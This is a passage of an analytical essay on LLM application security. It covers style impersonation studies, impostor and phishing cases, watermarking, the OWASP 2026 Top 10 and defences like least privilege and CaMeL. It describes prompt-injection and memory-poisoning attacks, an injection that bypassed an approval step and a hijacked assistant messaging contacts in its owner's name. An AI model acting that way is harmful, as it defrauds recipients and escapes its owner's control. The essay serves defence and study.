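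The opposing view is that impersonation needs no fault at all, so only a level concerned with use has room for it. Suppose the owner types the thief's request word for word into the same chatbot and gets the same email. The owner sends it to the firm's bookkeeper, and nothing is wrong. The thief sends it to the same bookkeeper, and it is fraud. The values of c, θ and y are identical in the two cases, so no function of these three can tell the harmful case from the harmless one. It takes a fourth quantity, u, for who uses the text and how:

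harm = h(y, u)

This shows that some harms depend on how the output is used. Other output may be bad however it is used, and real thieves might not make the kind of requests an honest owner would make.

### How a model imitates a person

A quick way to imitate someone with a language model is to put samples of their writing in the context and ask for a new text in the same style. Greetings, favourite phrases and punctuation in the samples make similar ones more probable in the reply. This requires no training, so a few samples are enough to try it.

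Fine-tuning on the person's messages takes more data, because a handful of messages isn't enough to tell the person's habits from chance features. But it matches style better than retrieved samples do, as with Panza, and lets a small model do work that would otherwise need a large one.

Small models with public weights run on ordinary computers. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) ran one on a laptop that cost about $2,500, where it wrote a 200-word email in around 20 seconds. When a model runs locally, no provider can refuse the request, close the account or apply the rules of a paid fine-tuning service. Anyone can also put samples of a person's writing in the context of a small offline model, but the imitation is usually worse.

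Fine-tuning changes θ, but that alone does not make this kind of impersonation a model-level risk. An adapter that a thief trains on a stolen mailbox can have exactly the same weights as one the mailbox's owner would have trained, so a developer who checked it for faults would find only a good style adapter.

### The 2025 warning about personalised text

Jovanovic, Alistarh and Iofinova, who had also worked on Panza, argue that researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on faked images, voices and video and neglected faked writing. They say an attacker needs few emails, since about 75 gave the same score on one standard measure of similarity as hundreds did. Human judges rated more than half of the resulting messages genuine, although the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. Emails are also easy to find, since ransomware gangs have published the private mail of many people who don't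 know it could be used to train a model.

Impersonation is expected to have two main uses. A fraudster could write to a victim in the style of a friend or colleague. An acquaintance with a grudge could send messages that damage the person imitated, such as a rude resignation or a confession to theft. In both cases the person imitated is harmed and often has no legal remedy.

To see whether existing safeguards would help, Iofinova and colleagues gave four requests to five models of the time: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini. The requests were for an angry resignation, a confession to stealing cash from a friend, a letter urging the writer's parents to promote an online shop, and a plea for an urgent loan through an unfamiliar website. Gemini, Llama and Phi wrote all four. ChatGPT did too, after asking for confirmation that the resignation should be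 angry. Claude did not fully comply with the first two requests, and in the loan letter it replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer.

Iofinova and colleagues attribute these results to a failure of safety training, which would put the fault in the model. That reading seems doubtful, because people do resign angrily, confess to friends and lose their wallets abroad, and a model that refused to help them would be failing honest users. Only the loan request contains a real warning sign, the strange payment site. The test also gave the models no samples of anyone's writing, and those models are at least two generations out of date, so it is weak evidence of how readily current models would imitate a named person.

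Iofinova and colleagues also give an incomplete answer to the objection that fraudsters already write well enough and gain nothing by matching a person's style. They reply that the threat is credible enough to act on now, but they have no measurements of whether recipients fall for an imitation more often than for any other well-written message. Their point about the second victim is stronger, because a person can object to a confession forged in their name even if nobody believes it.

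### How well imitations pass

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with people who know the person imitated. In three-minute chats, 114 participants talked with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then decided which it was. The models imitated 12 people in total. Some models had a sample of 15 to 38 messages in their context, while others were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that were trained on the person's chat history. Most of the models could also look up facts in a memory built from that history.

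| Who was chatting | Source of the style | Share of chats judged to be the real person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with memory | Sample in the context | 5.4% |
| o1, with memory | Sample in the context | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with memory | Sample in the context | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with memory | Fine-tuning on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with memory | Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
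| Llama 3.1 8B, no memory | Fine-tuning on the full history | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with memory | Fine-tuning on the full history | 44.4% |
| The real person | – | 70.5% |

Given enough examples, fine-tuning a small model clearly beat prompting a large one. Shi and colleagues say that 500 examples were enough, but a lead of 0.4 points over Claude is a tie. The memory also made little difference. The last row shows that participants took the real person for a machine almost 30 per cent of the time, so the best imitation was closer to passing than 44 per cent suggests. The computing cost less than $5.

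*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to imitate that person. Seven acquaintances ranked the volunteer's real replies first more often than any imitation. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred one model's replies to the real ones. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, and retrieval worked better for opinions. With one volunteer and 12 judges, the exact rates mean little, but the difference between acquaintances and strangers makes sense because strangers don't know how the volunteer normally replies.

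With enough samples in the context, a model may imitate a person better than the results for GPT-4o and o1 suggest. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, imitated one of the researchers using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Before each reply, the application retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive. Twenty of the researcher's friends each chatted with him and the model together and had to pick the real one. Seven picked the model. In another round, the model competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and judges chose the model in 7 of 10 games.

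Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The 7 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 18 to 57 per cent, so the model may have been nearly perfect or fairly poor. The judges' comments are more useful. They noticed that the model used too many emojis, repeated the same phrase three times and didn't push back when insulted. Only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, but the researchers had told them to expect a human impostor.

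#### Private people and famous ones

Tests with software as the judge give a much lower estimate for ordinary people. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by the same person and asked for a new review on another subject. They did this for 100 reviewers. Their software turned each text into a vector and measured the distance between two texts as

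d = 1 − cos(angle between their vectors)

Reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.265 of the originals. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Even Gemini's score came partly from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews repeated 743 sentences exactly, compared with 58 exact repeats between the reviewers' own texts. A prompt that forbade copying reduced the number only to 690. Copying might still work for a thief impersonating a boss, since a bookkeeper may find the boss's stock sentences reassuring, but it is a different skill from writing something new in the boss's style. Gupta and Ishihara also chose the 100 most consistent writers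 from a pool of 2,144. Consistent writers were easier to imitate, so the average person would probably be harder.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports a high score for imitated emails that is still consistent with this, because most of it came from the subject matter, which Gupta and Ishihara had deliberately changed. Six models received five samples from each of 400 everyday writers, with a summary of a real text to recreate. Software that checks whether two texts share an author accepted about 96 per cent of the imitated emails, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the blog posts. When four of the models wrote the emails from the summary alone, the software still accepted about 85 per cent. An AI detector also flagged most of the text, though it missed 54 per cent of the emails by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

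Fine-tuning can defeat such detectors. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with trained writers at imitating 50 celebrated authors. When the models had only instructions and samples in the context, expert readers favoured the human imitators by odds of about six to one on style, and a detector caught 97 per cent of the models' text. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the experts preferred the model's imitation about 74 per cent of the time, and the detector caught 3 per cent. The readers were choosing between two imitations, so the result does not show that anyone would take the model for the author. The fine-tuning also relied on authors' complete works, and few private people have published several books.

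In these experiments, models imitated private individuals poorly when given only a prompt and a few samples. Models fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands of messages often fooled people who knew the person. All the human judges knew they might be facing an impostor, but a bookkeeper reading the mail has no such warning. For this reason, Wellyanto and colleagues expect imitations to pass more easily in everyday use. A thief can also choose a recipient who has never met the person being imitated.

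None of this decides between the two views, because skill at imitation affects how large the risk is and not where it arises.

### An outsider, a hijacked assistant and a fake service

**An outsider imitates a person.** In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging service Signal under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor posed as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to CBS News in *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two got voicemails. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) quotes the State Department cable as referring to "AI-generated text and voice messages". Press reports quoted by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP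 say the impostor also imitated Rubio's writing style.

The Associated Press's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports on the November indictment of three people accused of stealing about $129 million from companies, often by targeting their accounting departments. Neither scheme requires an attack on an AI system, only a model that produces a voice or a message on request.

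The same technique can be used with the consent of the person imitated. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes election campaigns in the United States that use bots trained to sound like a candidate to exchange texts with voters. A voter who believes the candidate is typing may still feel deceived. Whether this counts as impersonation depends on what the campaign tells the voter, which is a fact about how the bot is used.

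An injection or a poisoned note can lead an assistant to write to its owner's contacts from the owner's account and in the owner's name. The best evidence for this is experimental and comes from the memory attacks by Torres and colleagues. More assistants can now send messages as well as read them. For example, Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages.

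This case of impersonation supports the view that faults seen in the output originate at other levels. The recipient sees a false message from a real account, but both the cause and the fix are at the input level. Checking the sender does not help, because the message does come from the owner's account.

**A fake service poses as a trusted one.** In early 2026, attackers using a profile called "Signal Support" wrote to German politicians, officials and journalists, told them that their accounts were at risk, and asked for a code and a PIN. With these, the attackers could take over the account and read incoming messages. In *Signal Phishing Attack*, Bernhard (2026) names a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service among the victims and reports digital evidence of Russian involvement. The trick does not require a language model, since a fixed message is enough, but a model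 would let the attackers answer thousands of people's questions at once in good German.

A fake chatbot like those Derner and colleagues describe works in the same way. The model behind it may be sound, but the chatbot is presented under a false name, and that name is in neither c nor θ.

### False statements and unchecked output

A model can write a falsehood from a clean context because training rewards probable text, which can be false. If a customer asks the mail assistant how long a guarantee lasts, and nothing in the context gives the answer, the assistant may write "two years" because many guarantees last that long. A customer who throws the receipt away after reading this suffers a loss that checking the contract would have prevented.

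Such an error gives some support to both views. The developer could have prevented it by retrieving the contract, which is a change to the input, or by using a model that more often outputs "I don't know". But how much harm it does depends on how much the reader relies on the answer, so the same error rate can be acceptable in a first draft and dangerous in a letter that nobody reads before it goes out.

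The case for a separate level is stronger when a program runs the model's output without checking it. Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot how to make a message pop up on a web page, and the model replies with correct code. If the application inserts the reply into its own page without marking it as plain text, the customer's browser runs the code instead of displaying it. Since the question was harmless and the answer correct, the fault is in the application and needs to be fixed there. The application should treat everything the model writes as untrusted by displaying it as plain text, passing it to databases through parameterised queries, and running any code in a sandbox.

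### Remedies in late 2026

#### Authenticating the sender

In email, the sending server can add a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the sender's domain has published. The signature proves which domain sent the message, not who wrote it. It stops a thief from using the firm's real address, but a thief can still register a similar-looking domain and sign messages from it. The fake Rubio account did not need a domain, because the address was only a name typed into a profile.

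Iofinova and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for signing messages were available but slow to be adopted, and that an acquaintance with access to the victim's devices could sign a forged message anyway. Assistants add another difficulty because a recipient may want to know whether a person or their software wrote a message, and whether the software had permission. In November 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues were still only proposing protocols for this.

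#### Keeping the samples out of reach

Messaging services can also restrict what assistants read. Signal now stops assistants such as Google Gemini and Apple's Siri from taking screenshots of conversations unless the user turns the protection off, according to SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026). The company says it still lacks good tools for this, particularly on Macs.

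Consent is a harder problem. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used for their imitation contained messages to or from 2,949 people. Critics of OpenAI's plugin objected that the other person in a conversation gets no notice and cannot opt out. Signal's default setting protects people only from their correspondents' assistants, and only if the correspondents leave it on. It does not protect people whose messages are in a mailbox that has already leaked.

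#### Labels and watermarks

A label is a statement that a machine wrote the text. It works for a campaign or company that intends to obey the law, but a fraudster will leave it off. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern meant to remain in the text even when there is no label. In a common design, before the model generates each token, software splits the vocabulary into two halves in a way that only someone with the key can repeat, and makes tokens from one half slightly more probable. A detector then counts how many tokens in the text came from the favoured halves.

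Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50 to 60 per cent. In a text of n tokens, the expected excess is 0.1n, and the standard deviation of the count in ordinary text is 0.5√n. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two:

z = 0.1n ÷ 0.5√n = 0.2√n

For a message of 25 tokens, z is 1, which ordinary text exceeds about one time in six. For 400 tokens, z is 4, which ordinary text exceeds about three times in 100,000. A long letter can therefore carry a reliable watermark, but a message like "call me, I've lost my phone" is too short. Paraphrasing the text with another model weakens the pattern, and someone who runs an open model can leave out the watermarking software.

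*Paladin*, by Pang, Meng and colleagues, puts the mark into the model's weights instead. The developer of an open model would fine-tune it before publication to add inconspicuous tags whenever it writes about typical phishing subjects. This is a backdoor used for defence, with the subject as the trigger. In tests on three families of open models, detection accuracy was above 90 per cent for the best variant in each setting and mostly above 85 per cent across the variants. Pang and colleagues designed the tags to survive further fine-tuning by criminals.

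The method, presented at a security conference in February 2026, works only if developers adopt it before release and keep the tags secret. Criminals can keep using the untagged models already in circulation. The method would also miss a forged resignation letter, which has nothing to do with phishing. Still, it shows that a developer can sometimes reduce an output-level risk by changing the weights, just as adversarial training reduces injection, so where a risk is fixed does not reliably show which level it belongs to.

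#### Laws on likeness and disclosure

When Iofinova and colleagues reviewed the law in early 2025, most of it covered faces and voices but not writing. The EU's AI Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, and requires disclosure of generated text only if someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Neither provision covers a private email written in a friend's style. A California law on digital replicas protects a person's voice and image but not their writing style. Another California law, on AI transparency, applies only to tools with more than a million users, which could exclude a model someone has downloaded and modified. A US federal rule prohibits posing as a business but does not prohibit posing as someone's relative.

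Enforcement has since grown, mainly against cloned voices. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (November 2026) reports on Texas laws and a new US Justice Department task force that deal with voice-cloning fraud. For written imitations, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a procedure modelled on copyright takedown notices that would let people demand the removal of an unauthorised clone of themselves. They were still having to propose this in November 2026, which suggests that the gap remains. A takedown would also remove only publicly hosted clones, not one on a thief's laptop.

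### Testing the two views

If impersonation comes down to faults of the input or the model, it should be possible to build a check that catches impostors and spares honest users without being told who is asking. If every impostor sent exactly what an honest user would send, no such check could do better than chance. Real impostors may be less careful and ask for fake payment links, jailbreak the model, or request messages in the names of 30 people in an afternoon. A provider could test this by mixing requests from accounts it has closed for impersonation with those of ordinary customers who write in their own style, then measuring how many of each a filter blocks. If the filter blocked nearly all the impostors' requests and few of the customers', there would be little reason to treat output as a separate level, at least for models that run on a provider's servers.

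Investigators could also record, for each known case, whether the impostor had to inject text into someone's application, break through a refusal or remove a safeguard by fine-tuning. If most had to, the output problems would mainly result from faults at the other two levels. If most used ordinary tools as intended, as the Rubio impostor could have done, a separate level concerned with use is necessary. Based on the cases and experiments so far, that level is necessary to cover outsiders, fake services and programs that run what they are given, but the hijacked assistant belongs at the input level.

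A further experiment would show how much imitating a manager's style matters. With an employer's agreement, researchers could send staff harmless test messages in three versions: a competent generic request, the same request in the manager's style, and one the manager wrote. If the imitation drew no more replies than the generic version, protecting people's writing samples would do little against fraud, and companies would do better to spend the money confirming payment requests by telephone.

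## Where incidents occur and where defences should sit

Experiments show how an LLM application can fail, but not which failures are most common in real use. That information would help a firm choose between a better injection filter and a telephone call before every payment. In August 2026 the software security foundation OWASP (2026) published the first edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* to draw partly on recorded incidents.

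### The OWASP list and its incident data

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of security practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents for the new edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them. Of the incidents, 6,639 (86 per cent) contained enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes still make up about 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents 25 per cent, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the voters.

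The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The last column applies the definitions of the three levels.

| Rank (2025 rank) | Entry | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Input |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data, passwords or trade secrets reaching the wrong people | Output, though the cause can be at any level |
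| 3 (6) | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or freedom to act than the job needs | Fits badly |
| 4 (3) | Supply chain | Compromised models, adapters, datasets and software from other suppliers | Fits badly |
| 5 (4) | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training, fine-tuning or retrieval data | Model, except for retrieval data, which is input |
| 6 (10) | Unbounded consumption | Use of computing power or money without a limit | Fits badly |
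| 7 (9) | Misinformation | Believable false statements that a person or program acts on | Output |
| 8 (7) | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other hidden text | Output, or input if a crafted request draws the text out |
| 9 (8) | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Poisoned searches, and leaks between customers who share a document store | Input for poisoned searches; the leaks are a fault in the store |
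| 10 (5) | Improper output handling | Passing the model's text to another program unchecked | Output |

A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling fell furthest, but OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's reply. Attackers can use this automatic fetching to steal data.

### Why prompt injection is first with so few incidents

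If OWASP had used the incidents alone, prompt injection would not be on the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so few clean cases reach a public database, which OWASP calls a "defense effect". On this account, the count is low because teams already spend money on defence, and incidents would soon rise if they stopped.

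The explanation is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it, since a risk that rarely causes harm would also produce a low count. Alternatively, voters may overrate injection because security specialists focus on attackers in their work. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* comes closest to this view, describing practitioners as attuned to risks that involve an attacker, while many recorded failures involve only an incorrect model output that a person or program relied on.

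Misinformation is the best evidence for the rival reading. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Because the vote made up three-quarters of the final score, it rose only from ninth to seventh. Mend.io goes further and calls failures without an attacker the most expensive. A count of incidents cannot support that claim, because a thousand small errors may cost less than one stolen customer database.

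How people record incidents may also explain part of the gap. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that sorts the ten entries into points of entry, amplifiers and impacts. If an injected email gets an assistant to leak a customer list, the firm will notice the leak but may never find the email. If the firm then reports the incident as sensitive information disclosure, the count for injection omits a case that injection caused. This would lower the count even if defences had no effect and the voters were right.

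Injection's first place also depends on how OWASP combined the two sources, and probably on a large lead in the vote. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would have scored 2 and ranked above it.

The incident data are too indirect to justify ranking prompt injection lower, but they don't support ranking it first either. The case for ranking excessive agency high is stronger, because it ranks high in both the vote and the incident data.

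### Three entries that fit the levels badly

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains excessive agency using the example of a tool that summarises email. The tool only needs to read its user's mail. It has too much functionality if it can also send mail, too much permission if it can send as any user in the company, and too much autonomy if it can send without asking.

These faults are in settings that a person chose before the model wrote anything, not in the context c or the weights θ. The nearest level is output, because the harm depends on what a program does with the output y. A request to forward a file is only text until a program carries it out, so y may be the same in a safe application and an unsafe one.

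Supply-chain risks are defined by how they reach an application. According to SC Media, OWASP includes third-party models, training data and adapters in this category, as well as ordinary software. A backdoored adapter changes the model's parameters θ, and a hostile tool description changes its context c. A tampered software package might copy the owner's mail to a stranger without involving the model.

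Unbounded consumption can do harm even when every answer is correct. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. If an application allows a user 60 requests an hour and each leads to 200 operations, the user can trigger 12,000 operations an hour without breaking the limit. The developer needs to cap operations and spending as well as requests. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* classifies resource exhaustion as an input threat, which fits an attacker who writes requests designed to use a lot of computation, but not an agent that gets stuck in a loop on an ordinary request.

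All three awkward entries resemble weaknesses in older software. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared the ten risks of the 2025 list with a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found direct counterparts for all but misinformation. Supply chain corresponds to running code from an untrusted source, excessive agency to missing authorisation, and unbounded consumption to uncontrolled use of resources. These three are therefore mostly faults in the software around the model, and developers have decades of experience in controlling them.

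Eric sorts the ten risks by where their defences belong, which is more helpful here than sorting by level. For six of them, the main defences can sit on the path of a single request, where they control what the model may read, what it may do, and what happens to its output. Supply chain and poisoning risks require checks on what a company acquires and trains on. Unbounded consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires a person or system to check the facts.

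### How many steps documented attacks take

OWASP's data include incident counts but don't trace how each incident unfolded. Brodt and colleagues traced 36 incidents and studies using their seven-step chain. Their tally lists 22 attacks that crossed at least four steps (13 with four and nine with five), and a count of the individual entries gives the same total. However, their abstract gives the total as at least 21, and their introduction as at least 15. The figure of 15 matches the count for 2025 and early 2026 alone.

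No attack crossed more than five steps. Counting the entries by step gives:

| Step | Attacks that included it, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more steps, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Brodt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attacks are maturing. They are probably right, but they chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to publish something more elaborate than the last one. Attacks with few steps can also do real damage. In November 2024, someone used a three-step attack to persuade an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

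Requiring approval for anything the assistant stores would be relevant to at most 17 of the 36 attacks in the table. Limiting what the assistant can do would be relevant to all 36, because each ended in an action, but it would not necessarily have stopped them all. The pattern is partly a result of looking at prominent attacks, since attacks that achieve nothing do not become prominent.

### A check at each level, or a system built for a fooled model

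One approach to defence puts a check at each level: screen the training data, filter the context, and inspect the output before anyone uses it. Each check suits the part it protects, and an attack that passes one may fail at the next. The other approach assumes that all these checks will sometimes fail. Invicti quotes the OWASP document's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The developer should instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

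Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for the security company Exabeam, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. This seems to conflict with the large improvement of newer Anthropic models on the same injection test, although a fixed test does not include techniques that attackers develop later. The case for containment holds even if Wilson is wrong, because even a rare failure will occur somewhere among millions of users.

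Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth gave a better reason in the same article. An attacker has some probability of fooling a model, but ordinary software can enforce the limits of the model's credentials every time. Limits on permissions also work whatever the cause. An assistant that cannot send mail won't forward the customer list, whether because of an injected message, a backdoor in its adapter or a plain mistake.

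The two approaches are compatible but differ on which defences to work on next. Citadelo notes that OWASP's advice gives filters a lower priority but still includes them.

Brodt and colleagues rated 21 kinds of defence. These are judgements, not measurements, but they show what each measure is likely to cost:

| Measure | Loss of usefulness | Work to install | Work to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
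| Filter for injected text | Low | Low | High |
| Least privilege | Medium | High | Medium |
| Separating instructions from data | High | High | Medium |
| Human approval | Medium | Medium | Low |

The filter is the easiest of the four defences to install, which partly explains why teams start with it. It is also the only one that teams must keep updating as attackers change their wording.

#### Least privilege

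Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that Wilson recommends using read-only tools where reading is enough and making each request with the identity and permissions of the user who asked. Credentials that expire quickly further reduce the opportunity for misuse.

The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. The expected loss from hijacking is roughly

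expected loss = P(the model is fooled) × loss if it is fooled

Suppose the mail assistant has a 1 per cent chance of being hijacked while it answers a request, and it can reach all 10,000 messages in the mailbox. The expected number of exposed messages is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If the application opens only the 20 messages in the conversation that the owner asked about, the expected number is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. A filter would have to cut the chance of hijacking by a factor of 500 to reduce the expected exposure as much. These figures weight all messages equally, though, and an attacker may want something in those 20.

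Restricting an assistant's access makes it less flexible. If it can read only one conversation, it cannot answer "has anyone else complained about this supplier?". The developer can widen its access for such a request and narrow it again afterwards, but someone has to write rules for when to do this.

#### Separating trusted from untrusted data

An assistant that must both read strangers' messages and act on its owner's behalf needs more than narrow permissions. The developer can also prevent untrusted text from affecting which actions the assistant takes. In the simplest version, called plan-then-execute, the model writes its whole plan from the owner's request before it opens any mail, and the application allows only the actions in that plan.

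Brodt and colleagues point out that injected text may still alter the details of a planned action, such as the contents of a message. They also describe attacks that get around the plan by leaving an instruction in the conversation, which the model follows when it makes a new plan for the owner's next request.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describe a stricter design called CaMeL. It works in three stages:

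1. A planning model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a set of rules before each tool call.

If the owner asks the mail assistant to send Anna the file she requested in her last message, the program finds that message, has the second model extract the file name, finds the file and sends it to Anna's address from the owner's contacts. If the message also contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to a stranger, the planning model never sees it, so the program has no such step. The hidden text could still cause the second model to return "customer list" as the file name. The rules would then have to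 stop the program from sending that file to Anna, for instance because she is not allowed to read it.

This is close to a parameterised query, because the untrusted text supplies values but cannot add operations. The guarantee comes from the software around the models, so it holds even if both models are easy to manipulate. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security. That is about a twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent completed by an agent with no defence.

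Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a request such as "do whatever Anna asks" depends on a message that the planner is not allowed to read. Someone also has to write the rules, and loose rules give little protection. The design doesn't check facts either, so an assistant can still repeat a stranger's false claim about a bank account in a summary for its owner. Even so, the protection is worth a seven-point loss for an agent that can move money or send files, and models that are better at writing programs may lose less.

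#### Human approval

An application can also ask a person for approval before it sends, pays, deletes or stores anything. This check needs little maintenance because it does not depend on how the attack works.

Human approval depends on the reviewer's attention, and someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day will soon approve the next one without reading it. Careful reviewers can also miss an attack. Brodt and colleagues include a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in their collection of attacks, in which an injection caused GitHub's coding assistant Copilot to add a backdoor to a program in a form that could pass human code review. In another attack, on the coding tool Cursor, the injection bypassed the approval step.

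Approval is best kept for the few actions that are hard to undo. The application should build the approval screen from the actual tool call, showing the real address and attachment. If the model writes the description, a hijacked model can describe a theft as a routine reply.

#### An objection to adding gates

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts OWASP's advice in principle but told ReversingLabs that the industry will misread it as a call for more gates. He argues that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt, which may mean giving it more agency.

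This objection is strong against reviewing behaviour but weak against limiting permissions, because removing an assistant's ability to send mail does not require predicting what it will try to do. Fast feedback also comes too late for a payment that has already left the country. It helps with reversible mistakes that an agent makes within the permissions it needs, such as misfiled messages and wrong dates, which no permission rule would catch.

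### What three checks add up to

Suppose each of three checks misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the second and third checks add nothing and the share stays at 10 per cent. Most real combinations will fall somewhere between. One way to describe them is to let s be the share of attacks that all three checks are bound to miss, and to treat the remaining misses as independent. The share that gets through is then

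s + (1 − s) × ((0.1 − s) ÷ (1 − s))³

| Attacks in the shared blind spot (s) | Attacks that get past all three checks | Successes in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 107 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 501 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

If the checks share a blind spot of 1 per cent, the combination is about eleven times worse than it would be if they failed independently. A fourth check of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly everything that still gets through is in the blind spot.

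Checks are likely to share blind spots when they are language models. Mend.io, which sells code-checking software, argues that a checker from the same model family as the writer will overlook the same faults. The company has an interest in saying so, but Brodt and colleagues also warn that a group of models voting on an action can fail together. In tests by Torres and colleagues, two different filters both missed nearly all the memory attacks phrased as ordinary statements of fact, so using one after the other would have achieved very little.

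Checks that work in different ways should miss fewer of the same attacks. A filter fails when hostile text looks harmless, but a permission limit does not depend on reading the text. Telephoning a supplier to confirm a new account number relies on neither. Multiplying the checks' miss rates also works only for attacks that meet every check. A screen for training data is not applied to an email containing injected instructions, and a filter on incoming mail is not applied to a tampered adapter. A developer with one check at each level may therefore have only one defence against each of three different attacks.

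Every check also blocks some legitimate requests. If each of three checks wrongly blocks 2 per cent of them, independently of the others, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. That is close to the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL, which provides a security guarantee that the three checks do not.

If an assistant reads strangers' text and can take actions, developers should therefore first limit its permissions, then separate untrusted text from the choice of actions. Filters, and training that makes models harder to fool, reduce how often those limits are needed. An application that only writes text for people to read has few permissions to remove, so most of the effort should go into checking facts. Citadelo lists one of OWASP's methods for this, which is to separate making a claim from acting on it and require a check in between.

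### Records that would show where to spend

Existing incident data count only harms that somebody noticed and reported. Testing the "defense effect" also requires data on failed attempts. Companies could publish how many injections their filters and permission limits stopped, along with how many requests they handled. A large number of blocked attempts would support OWASP's explanation, as would a higher rate of successful attacks at firms with weak defences. If even weakly defended applications saw few attempts and small losses, the voters probably overrated injection.

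Each incident record should list separately how the attack got in, what the assistant was able to do, and how much harm followed, measured in money lost or people affected. One incident could then count as both an injection and a disclosure, and many trivial errors would not outweigh one serious theft. Companies should record incidents without an attacker in the same form, because otherwise comparisons between attacks and misinformation will remain subjective.

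New reporting rules will reveal only some incidents. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours when someone is actively exploiting a flaw in a product. But the Act covers products, not how customers deploy agents. A firm that gave a sound assistant far too many permissions may have no product flaw to report, even though excessive agency is the risk on which the votes and the incident data match most clearly.

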